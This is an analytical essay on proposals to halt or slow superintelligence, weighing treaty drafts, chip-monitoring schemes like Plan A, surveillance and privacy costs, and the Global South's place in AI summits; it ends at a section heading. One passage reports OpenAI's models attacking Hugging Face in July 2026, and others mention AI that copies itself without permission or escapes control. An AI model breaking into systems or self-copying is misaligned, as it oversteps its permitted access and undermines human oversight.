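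The October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which Aguirre's institute organized, names no limits on chips and no enforcement agency. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), which argues that the proposed ban would be futile and possibly dangerous, reported more than 30,000 signatures within days. Those signatures are weak evidence of support for inspections or strikes on data centers, because signers didn't have to take a position on either. Unlike MIRI's draft, the statement would require strong public support before the prohibition is lifted. It doesn't say how to measure that support or whose support counts, though voters in Indonesia and Nigeria could reasonably expect theirs to.

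*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes many of the same security tools but no halt to development. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They compare AI to nuclear weapons and propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a regime in which any state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect rivals to sabotage its projects, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centers. They also want governments to track advanced chips, guard model weights against theft and keep both from terrorists, and they want the United States to stay competitive.

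This plan would be worse for the Global South than a halt in one respect, because the leading countries would accept no equal limit on their own development. Deterrence protects only states that can cripple a rival's data center, and few countries in Africa or Latin America could. The plan might ask less of ordinary citizens, since it has no 16-chip rule and no general ban on research. It rejects moratoria partly out of doubt that rivals would comply. MIRI's team doubted that the deterrence would work and in April 2025 published a list of the changes it would need.

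### Nonproliferation and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the shared premise of these plans in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform society because people and organizations adapted slowly. They expect audits, monitoring, secure design and other ordinary means to keep AI under human control, and they consider a sudden leap to uncontrollable superintelligence too speculative to justify drastic policies.

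Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. They think it is infeasible because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to maintain the same restrictions. They also think it is dangerous because it would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Many services would then depend on the same models and share their flaws, and society would be unprepared if a model leaked. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defenses against attackers, such as software security and screening for dangerous biological materials.

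MIRI's own calculations support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about feasibility, since both sides expect falling costs to make a fixed limit on chips ineffective. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must also restrict research, which Narayanan and Kapoor would count as one of the harsher measures they predicted. Their objection about concentration applies less well to a halt, because nobody could build a stronger model to monopolize. It applies better to the treaty's own institutions, whose records of chips, training runs and researchers would be an attractive target for spies.

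Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be too cheap to carry out and too hard to defend against, and that defenders who could eventually win may not have enough time. This is a strong reply about misuse, though an attacker with a design for a disease still has to make and spread it, and resilience targets those steps. On a superintelligence that escapes control, the two sides disagree mostly about whether such a system is coming and what it could do, rather than about policy. Resilience would fail completely against a system that could defeat every defense, while MIRI's draft would impose severe restrictions unnecessarily if no such system is coming. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models counts against relying on ordinary oversight alone, but a break-in at one company is far from a threat to everyone.

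Poorer countries with few security specialists and weak disease surveillance would also struggle to build the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and their attackers would still get cheap, powerful AI. These countries would avoid foreign inspectors but would need foreign help to build their defenses.

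## 2026: Plan A, calls to slow down and the charge of a global panopticon

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limits on who can build powerful AI partly because such limits would leave it with a few companies. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts about AI, published *AI 2040*, a plan meant to control chips tightly and still spread AI widely. The group recommends this plan, which it calls Plan A, and presents it as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and nobody builds a superintelligence until 2040. Its default forecast is that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, and that the result will be either human extinction or a tiny group of people in control of the world.

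Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors in the group give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They also estimate a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Either outcome matters for civil liberties because governments could end up with the monitoring equipment but without the protection that justified it.

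### The scheme

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the plan's rules for AI chips in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*:

- Factories that make the chips would register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers, such as Google, would do the same, and would need permission to resell.
- Data centers would register, accept inspections and show that they are very secure against cyberattack.
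- Software in the chips would eventually let either Washington or Beijing stop them at any time. Until it is ready, governments would use cruder off switches.
- Data centers that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove that they run the code they claim to run.

He isn't a neutral source. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he says that the scenario includes some of his writing and that he recently recommended grants to organizations building its verification technology.

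According to the same post, the two governments would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centers that each side's auditors can visit. The AI Futures Project expects this to find 98.5 percent of the chips. It assumes that China would hide the rest, and calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to become a serious threat. In a comment under a blog post about the plan, a member of the group estimated a chance of around 10 percent that such a project would match top human experts undetected before 2040.

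Each side would also be able to destroy the other's computing power, which the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. China would put some of its data centers in Canada and the United States would put some in Mongolia, where the rival could reach them.

Plan A would halt superintelligence, with a planned end to the halt, and let less capable AI keep improving under a rising limit. This makes it quite different from MIRI's draft treaty.

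| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No new runs above 10^24 FLOP | A ceiling that rises until about 2040 |
| Research | Bans on funding, teaching or publishing some of it | Companies must publish it, and regulators forbid the use of dangerous methods |
| New open-weight models | None trained above 10^24 FLOP | None from big companies after 2030 |
| Small owners | Up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites | AI chips go to licensed data centers; ordinary devices are exempt |
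| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Each government regulates its own companies while others check |

Researchers would be much freer under Plan A. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued for security clearances and criminal penalties to stop researchers from sharing discoveries, a member of the group replied that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. But he was "open to doing the more hardcore thing" if governments had the will and someone found a way to reduce the harm.

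Small owners of AI chips might do worse under Plan A than under MIRI's draft, which would let a university laboratory keep ten H100s on site. In summarizing Plan A, Alexander writes that all new and existing AI chips should go to audited data centers, and mentions no exemption for small clusters.

The plan would also reach beyond computing. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the scenario limits the United States to 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, and confines AI-run industry to special economic zones monitored much like the data centers. The numerical limits would hardly constrain an economy like today's, but they matter because the group expects AI to make growth explosive. The zones would put much of the new economy inside inspected areas.

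### What the critics object to

Alexander says that several people called the plan an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Séb Krier, a policy specialist who used to work for the British government, made a more careful version of the charge. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's rebuttal, quotes him at length. Krier thinks that state power enabled more past horrors than commerce did. He objects to tapping data center networks and to giving governments the means to shut down 90 percent of training compute. He argues that the verification system is "designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse".

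The group answers that the US government can already see what goes on in data centers if it wants to, and that the president can take over a company under the Defense Production Act or cut off its revenue with export controls. "How exactly is Plan A giving them more power than they already have?" it asks. It argues that the taps spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what only the US government can see now.

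The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports part of this, since one letter was enough to shut down two models. But switching a service off is different from reading what passes through it. Today an American agency that wants a customer's conversations generally needs a legal demand, which the company can challenge in court. A permanent tap would make access technically easy, leaving only the rules on its use to protect the customer. It would also give a foreign government's inspectors a reason to be present. Friedman points out that the two sides would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used inspections in Iraq for spying in the 1990s.

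How much the taps would reveal depends partly on whether devices can check a computation without exposing its content, which engineers have not yet shown at this scale. The plan's other protection is zero data retention, meaning that a company keeps no record of what its customers ask. Critics note that the guarantee is small. It would cover consumer services on up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, and a weaker, probabilistic version would cover up to 100 million. Up to 100 billion, a million times as many as the full guarantee would cover, could run with no such protection. The group expects most work to pass through AI by then, so the unprotected computing would include a great deal of business, political and private life.

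Governments could also drop the privacy rules and keep everything else. Under the plan, a country that breaks the chip rules risks the destruction of its data centers, but one that reads its citizens' messages faces no comparable penalty. The group's best answer is that customers could switch among many companies in different countries. That would help a dissident whose government blocks foreign providers less than it would help a European with several to choose from.

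Other defenders think the charge of authoritarianism reflects a disagreement about AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doesn't endorse the plan, but says that people who equate chip controls with dictatorship mostly doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. He agrees that if they are right, nobody should adopt anything like Plan A. He adds that free countries have already put up with worse, such as the COVID-19 lockdowns, income tax reporting and the war on drugs. These examples show that a country can restrict people severely and stay a democracy. They give less reason to expect restrictions to end when the emergency does, since the war on drugs has lasted more than fifty years.

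### Xanax and cocaine

Alexander's reply is the most detailed defense of the chip rules. He distinguishes the direct harms of regulation, which come from the restriction itself, from the indirect harms, which come from enforcement and evasion. A cocaine ban directly harms people who enjoy the drug by keeping it from them. Its indirect harms include no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug cartels.

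He expects the direct cost of Plan A's chip rules to add a few percent to the price of AI chips, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year. He concludes that people who talk about Orwell must mean the indirect costs, and he sees no reason why these should be higher for paperwork in chip factories than in other industries.

He compares Plan A to the regulation of controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers and pharmacies have to register and submit to inspections, pharmacies also have to guard against theft, and each sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors in the state can consult. Xanax still costs about $14 for a month's supply. The rules cause doctors and patients a lot of aggravation, including missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but they haven't produced a police state. There are fewer chip factories than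 drug factories, and they belong to larger companies, so he thinks they would be easier to regulate. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden, and would otherwise have little effect on freedom.

This is a good argument against the idea that any product register leads to tyranny, but his own distinction weakens the comparison. In the United States, the same agency controls Xanax and cocaine under the same law, the Controlled Substances Act. The raids in his example are therefore an indirect result of the system he presents as harmless. Even Xanax has a black market, in which counterfeit pills often contain fentanyl.

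Cocaine enforcement is so much more brutal because many people want the drug outside the licensed channels and can hide it in a pocket. Demand outside legal channels is partly a problem for AI chips too, since smugglers already trade in them. Hiding them is mostly not a problem for Plan A, because a cluster big enough to matter fills a building and uses a great deal of electricity. It is a much bigger problem for MIRI's draft, under which inspectors would be looking for 17 chips and might use police stings to find them. Alexander's comparison therefore supports Plan A more than it supports a strict halt.

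The medicine database is also a poor example of harmless record-keeping. Doctors use such databases to prevent addiction and dangerous combinations of drugs, but in Oregon the Drug Enforcement Administration demanded patients' prescription records from the state's database for investigations, without a judge's warrant. The ACLU intervened for patients and a doctor and won in federal court in 2014, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2017. This function creep happened within a system that Alexander describes as barely affecting anyone outside it.

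Drug regulation also has no equivalent of the off switch. Pharmacies still have pills in stock after a regulator closes a Xanax factory, but if Beijing stopped the chips in an American data center, or Washington stopped those in a Brazilian one, every hospital and newspaper using them would lose service at once. Alexander includes the switch among the chip rules but leaves it out of his estimate of their costs.

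### Phones, laptops and home servers

Alexander says nobody would need a license for a laptop or phone. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so cheaper devices don't contain one, and linking many small chips is inefficient because they exchange data slowly and have too little memory. The largest training run spread over scattered machines reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and it still used AI chips. He cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. That is several hundred million machines, too many for any government to enlist in secret.

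The exemption depends on how much consumer hardware is made. If production were on course to reach about twice today's level, the plan would have governments limit it with tradable permits, redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or do both. At current growth rates that would happen in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI sped up the economy. Buyers would then pay something like a tax until manufacturers had redesigned their chips, a period Alexander expects to be brief.

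His estimate is for today's devices and, as he presents it, leaves out better algorithms. If these cut the computing needed by two-thirds every year, the rate MIRI's researchers use, then after four years about 0.1 percent of the world's devices, or several million machines, would be enough. Criminals have hijacked that many before, though training a model over home internet connections is far harder than sending spam. The plan's openness would add to the problem. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, companies would have to publish new algorithms even when the governments had decided that they were too dangerous to use. People with enough home computers to train a model could then read the forbidden methods.

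Some readers of Astral Codex Ten worried instead that the controls would reach ordinary computers. One who runs old server hardware at home feared that officials would take it away or make him register it. Another predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below the legal limit, developers would train AI on them, and officials would respond by extending the limit until it covered nearly every computer. Others replied that AI chips already differ a good deal from ordinary ones and that the law draws arbitrary lines all the time. One pointed out that American food inspectors tolerate three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four. But chipmakers, unlike apple butter makers, would earn a lot by getting close to their limit.

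By Alexander's own distinction, redesigned chips would be a direct cost for everyone who buys a computer. Training AI and drawing video game graphics both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, so a chip that did one badly would probably do the other worse too, unless it could recognize what its owner was doing. A chip that was worse at both would be an inconvenience, while one that could recognize its owner's activity would be much closer to what critics fear. Alexander doesn't say which he has in mind.

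### Surveillance that already exists

Alexander also argues that critics ignore comparable rules when nobody announces them as a plan. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to identify their customers and their customers' customers, certify that the sites were physically secure and have a third party test the chips, and hardly anyone protested. Banks already report suspicious payments. In February, after a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada, it emerged that about a dozen OpenAI employees had earlier debated whether to tell the police about the killer's use of ChatGPT. The company had banned the account but decided not to report it.

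He is right that much of the outrage is selective. But the January rules, as he acknowledges, were conditions for selling certain chips to China, so they were much narrower than a rule for every buyer everywhere. People who dislike bank reporting or OpenAI's monitoring can also consistently oppose Plan A, and several of his readers did. He answers that Plan A's guarantee of zero data retention would end the monitoring of chats, but it would do so only for the share of consumer use it covers.

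### Open models and countries outside the deal

Alexander accepts one loss of freedom, the end of new open-weight models, without much argument. He thinks companies might stop giving them away by 2030 anyway, because training could cost $10 billion by then. In their place, Plan A would publish the algorithms, so any company with enough computing power could build a comparable model. Middle powers would get a share of computing power for joining. The AI Futures Project predicts that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power.

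He names two weaknesses himself. A less idealistic government might ban open weights and never require open algorithms, and the US government can usually threaten foreign companies into blocking American users. In either case, people would lose the models they could run privately without gaining a choice of providers.

For most of the Global South, published algorithms would be a poor substitute for open models. A startup in Nairobi can download an open model today and run it on rented machines or a good desktop computer, but to use a published training method it would need the kind of data center that few African countries have. Having three to six leading countries instead of today's two would still leave out almost every country in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The share of compute promised to middle powers might reach Brazil or Indonesia, but perhaps not Malawi.

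These countries would also have little say. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize a podcast about the plan, emphasize that each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. But in one dispute in the scenario, a training method is forbidden because most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography and assumes worldwide agreement would be "surprisingly easy" to get. Mongolia would host American data centers because China could reach them, so Mongolians would bear the risk of an attack in a dispute their government had not caused.

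A full shutdown, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, would avoid much of this inequality among companies, since none could continue. The group chose Plan A instead mainly because it expects a complete stop to be less stable. The reviewer on LessWrong thinks slowing research tenfold would take "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", because nobody could draw a clear line between permitted and forbidden work.

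### Slowing down on the companies' terms

Plan A would hurt the leading AI companies badly, since they would have to publish the methods that set them apart. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown on different terms. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it, and that Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds leading models, wrote "Dario is right".

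This would threaten privacy much less than Plan A or MIRI's draft. Evaluators inside a few companies would mainly study models and the people who build them, and would need no register of chips or researchers elsewhere. The weakness is that if the companies agree on how fast to go, they also decide what counts as too fast, and a slowdown that binds them all equally would tend to preserve their lead over everyone else. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies would probably need a government's permission, and with it some public oversight.

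Critics on the left who already object to deregulation, as Truthout does, have reason to distrust a pace the firms set for themselves. But embedded evaluators could find things a company would rather hide, provided the company can't choose or dismiss the evaluators or keep their findings secret.

The Sanders–Casar bill, introduced the same month, would instead give the decision to Congress and the courts. That addresses the complaint that the industry writes its own rules, at least for Americans. A developer in São Paulo who rents American machines would also have to comply with the bill's limit, but has no representative in Congress.

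## 2023 to 2026: which countries negotiate limits on AI

Critics say that international meetings on dangerous AI leave out the Global South. Brazilian developers have no representative in the US Congress, but their government has joined several of these meetings. Attendance lists and signatures can be used to check the critics' claim, though the answer depends on what one counts.

### Four summits

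Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. Eight were lower- or middle-income countries of Africa, Asia or Latin America: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. About one in seven UN members took part, but they have about 60 percent of the world's people, mainly because they include India and China.

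| Summit | Countries that endorsed the final text | African countries among them (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | 3 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 for the leaders' declaration, 27 for a ministers' statement | 0 and 3 |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | About 7 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | 12 |

The ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration were all rich. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the summits as running on two tracks, a large one that included China and a small one for US allies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China did not sign the Seoul Declaration but signed at the Paris summit. The most specific promises in Seoul came from companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese startup Zhipu AI, which agreed to write frameworks for keeping the risks of their models tolerable.

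In Paris, the United States and Britain, two leading AI powers, refused to sign a statement that Kenya, India and Brazil had accepted. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and included too little about national security.

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in the Global South. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) names 90 countries, including the United States and China, as endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) put the number of countries taking part at about 118, so many attended without signing. All 27 EU members endorsed the declaration, but only 12 African countries did. Nigeria and South Africa are missing, though Nigeria had endorsed the Bletchley text. A country's absence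 doesn't prove that it objected. The ministry's list is longer than the press counts from the week of the summit, which suggests that some governments signed late.

Roughly three-quarters of the world's people live in the 90 countries. By this measure the series became much more inclusive in a little over two years. About 103 governments are missing, and 42 of them are African, more than from any other region.

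The content of the declarations that countries endorsed also changed. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned problems of control. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the word "safety" and uses "voluntary" ten times. Fortune (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Neither declaration was binding, but the Bletchley text at least treated frontier AI as a common danger.

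The summit texts may have weakened partly because more countries attended, since governments with few chips and no AI companies have more to say about access than about runaway models. But Donald Trump also replaced Joe Biden between the second summit and the third, and France and India both wanted investment. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, says that "every major power chose innovation over accountability" in 2025. The great powers lost interest in limits at about the same time as more countries joined the summits, and four summits are too few to separate the two causes.

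### The letter against Bletchley

More than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners criticized the Bletchley summit in an open letter to Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. According to Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* (2023), the signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International, ARTICLE 19, Access Now, Mozilla and the main American and international trade union federations.

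The letter said that the summit had marginalized the "communities and workers most affected by AI". UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions that signed the letter, quotes the letter's complaint that the meeting was closed to outsiders and gave too much attention to "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of the most advanced AI systems. The signatories also said that the companies building those systems were trying to shape the rules.

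The complaints about who came and what they discussed are separate. Inviting more unions and human rights groups would have answered the first. The second depends on the view that existential risks are remote, and a reader who disagrees can accept everything in the letter about corporate influence and still want a summit on frontier AI. The letter was about people, many of them in Britain, whom AI systems already affected at work or in dealings with the state, and it had little to do with which governments were present. Critics who cite it as evidence that poorer countries were shut out are overstating what it shows.

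### The 118 countries in none of the initiatives

The most quoted figure on exclusion comes from an advisory body appointed by the UN secretary-general. In 2024 it compared seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118, mainly in the Global South, took part in none.

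The count of seven countries in every initiative means little, because one of the initiatives was a ministers' statement from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, which no other country could have joined. The count of 118 countries in none is more informative, but it omits UN agreements. Okolo and Raji point out that UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, has 194 member states and adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. By October 2025 this omission was going unmentioned. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) describes 118 countries as "not party to any significant international AI governance initiative".

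The figure is also out of date. By a rough count, 30 of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, such as Bhutan, Bolivia and Mozambique, belonged to none of the seven initiatives. That would leave around 90 countries outside all eight. But the declaration sets no limits on AI, so endorsing it has given those 30 countries very little say over limits.

None of the seven initiatives caps the development of AI. Of the sampled efforts, only the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights became a binding treaty, and by July 2025 it had 16 signatories, none from the Global Majority, as Okolo and Raji report. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped negotiate it, which is what critics usually ask for, so exclusion from the drafting can't explain why those five hadn't signed.

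### The UN's forums and China's offer

The UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote, agreed in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says that the panel's preliminary report covered deepfakes used for sexual violence, the environmental harm from data centers, and the lack of robust ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents. The panel also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instruments, most of them voluntary.

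The meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested a first target for 2027, with shared terminology, comparable risk categories, a common format for incident reports, and tests that work in many languages. The incident reports would also matter to a treaty to stop superintelligence. If companies and governments reported serious incidents in a common format, a country without AI laboratories could judge the danger for itself instead of relying on assurances from the United States or China.

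Chatham House says plainly that the process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. The process therefore has the least power of any forum over the companies a halt would need to stop, although it has the widest membership.

China has presented itself as the champion of the countries left out. In October 2023 it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, promising to "promote equal rights and opportunities for all nations". Global Partners Digital (2023) notes that the announcement came a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. In July 2025, three days after an American plan to "achieve global dominance", China published an action plan that emphasized the Global South and respect for sovereignty. It also proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. In 2026 China's top diplomat said that Beijing was "accelerating" the creation of the organization,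 according to Semafor.

Governments that the Diffusion Rule put in its middle group could reasonably find this offer attractive, but it would not limit China's own developers. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* predicts that the United States and China will both court countries in the Global South and then press them to align with one side, and it finds that neither plan offers a credible way to bridge the differences. Joining a bloc would bring a country chips or standards, and perhaps a vote within the bloc, but no say over what the other bloc builds.

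### Washington and Beijing alone

On September 25, 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The name is misleading because President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and his officials use "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI of every kind. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version of the agreement, which is almost identical but uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither version mentions a limit on development.

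Before Trump traveled to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Biden and Xi had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. No written statement from the talks includes the new agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

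Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. The rental rule affects the countries that host these data centers, though they had no part in the talks.

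People who want the two powers to lead can take some comfort from this, because an incident channel is useful and rivals who discuss testing may later discuss limits. But it is far from a halt. The two governments met without any developing countries present, yet they agreed on less than the 28 governments at Bletchley had put in writing.

### What governments and scholars of the Global South ask for

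Okolo and Raji object to countries being asked "to participate on the sidelines" or to sign agreements that others have already drafted. They propose rotating leadership, as in the G7 and G20, regional working groups with real power to decide, and public money so that officials and researchers from poorer countries can attend. They also want ways for countries to complain when a system fails them. These proposals could apply to strict or loose rules.

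Governments have mostly asked for access to AI. The New Delhi Declaration says that AI's promise is "best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" and asks for affordable computing and connectivity. India wrote the declaration as host, but it is a rising AI power with companies to promote, so it doesn't speak for everyone. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, which Chatham House cites as an example of countries pooling resources to depend less on the superpowers.

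It would be wrong to infer that these governments dislike limits. Okolo and Raji describe several bills that would restrict AI more tightly than American federal law does:

- Brazil's would prescribe penalties and require a risk assessment before a system reaches the market.
- Chile's would cover every AI system operating in the country, including those deployed from abroad, and has a category of unacceptable risk.
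- Mexico's would require a regulator's approval before deployment.
- Kenya's would require licenses for robotics and AI, although critics think it would be hard to enforce and might hinder innovation.

All of these were still bills when Okolo and Raji wrote, and bills often fail to pass. They also regulate the sale and use of AI, while a halt would regulate training. That fits their sponsors' situation, since a country that imports nearly all its AI can inspect a product at the border but not a training run in Texas. A government with such a law might still support a halt as the only way to regulate training.

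Some researchers in the Global South take the most extreme dangers of AI seriously. Researchers linked to the ILINA Program, which studies AI safety and governance from Nairobi, wrote *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome*, the 2023 paper on hosting data centers. They dispute the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe matter for preventing an AI catastrophe. They argue that countries such as India and Singapore could have real influence, as could coalitions of developing countries, partly because such coalitions have shaped multilateral rules before. Cecil Abungu, one of those researchers, later co-wrote a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI on why Global South countries need to care about highly capable AI.

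People in Nairobi also fear superintelligence, so critics of a halt can't treat that fear as a purely Northern preoccupation. But advocates of a two-power treaty can't count these people as allies, because they want a say in how the world handles the danger.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines comes closer to demanding strong limits. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 200 prominent people signed. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviors and uses to ban, and to enforce the bans. The organizers' examples include AI that copies itself without permission and the use of AI for mass surveillance. Someone who fears inspectors could sign it more easily than MIRI's draft treaty, although enforcing a ban on self-copying systems would also require inspecting laboratories.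 None of the forums described above had agreed on such limits by late November 2026.

### Two powers or everyone

The practical case for letting a few countries lead is strong. The United States and China have most of the advanced chips and nearly all of the leading developers, so a treaty without them would not stop the developers closest to superintelligence. Small groups also reach agreement faster. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed a moderate version of this approach for the AI summits. A core track on advanced AI would bring together governments chosen for their AI capabilities, experts, jurisdiction over leading developers or regulations. A second track, open to more countries, would discuss AI in the public interest.

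Core members would decide who may host the summits and would sit on the committee that runs them. Velasco and colleagues also want the leading AI companies in the core track, possibly as observers. OpenAI might then attend the core talks while Nigeria was in a separate track on opportunities. They are right that the people who control the technology have to attend, but capability is a strange test for deciding who may speak about a danger to everyone, and it gives more votes to countries with more chips.

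The opposing principle is that everyone who bears a risk should have a say in it. If a superintelligence could kill everybody, Malawi has as much at stake as Texas. The principle is appealing, but it doesn't specify what form a country's say would take, and two rules that give every country an equal voice lead to opposite results. If each country could veto the creation of a superintelligence, one veto would be enough for a halt, and some government would probably use it. If each country could instead veto restrictions on its own development, there would be no halt, since at least one government would surely want the growth.

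An advocate of a halt would say that imposing one without every country's consent is morally different from building superintelligence without it, because nobody may endanger others without their consent, whereas people routinely accept limits on dangerous conduct. A factory needs its neighbors' permission to poison the river, but they can forbid the poisoning without the factory's permission. This argument works if superintelligence is like poison. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of medicine and growth will say that the halt harms its people and that it should be able to veto it. Applying the principle therefore depends on first deciding how dangerous the technology is.

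A vote by governments would also differ from a vote by the people at risk, because Liechtenstein would count as much as India and many of the governments would be autocracies. Judging by what 90 countries endorsed in New Delhi, a majority might also reject a halt, and advocates who appeal to the rights of the unrepresented should be ready for that.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a way to combine the two approaches. Velasco and colleagues cite it as an example of how a clear scope helps a treaty succeed. It also shows how a treaty can gain members. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it first, and China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for the transition. Every country in the UN has since joined. If members can't reach consensus on cutting a controlled chemical faster, the decision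 needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

An AI treaty could require separate majorities of the countries with frontier developers and those without. If only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority there would need both of them. They would keep the vetoes that MIRI's draft gives them, and the rest of the world would gain one. This would slow decisions, and a chip limit that has to fall as algorithms improve can't always wait for a hundred governments to vote. The treaty could let officials lower the limit provisionally and require a vote within a few months. The ozone treaty's members tightened their schedules several times under a similar rule, but they were cutting chemicals that had substitutes and that no army wanted to keep.

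## 2024 to 2026: verification that protects privacy

Armies want to keep their advanced AI chips, so governments are unlikely to accept limits on them without proof that rivals are obeying. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would get that proof by examining a developer's code and data. Privacy-preserving verification would instead let a developer prove that it had followed a rule without revealing its code, data or users. For example, American and Chinese officials could learn that a hospital in São Paulo had stayed below the limit without seeing its patients' scans.

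Most of the methods use a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and the hash alone doesn't reveal the contents. A developer that hands over the hash of its training data today can show next year that it hasn't changed the data.

### Remote attestation

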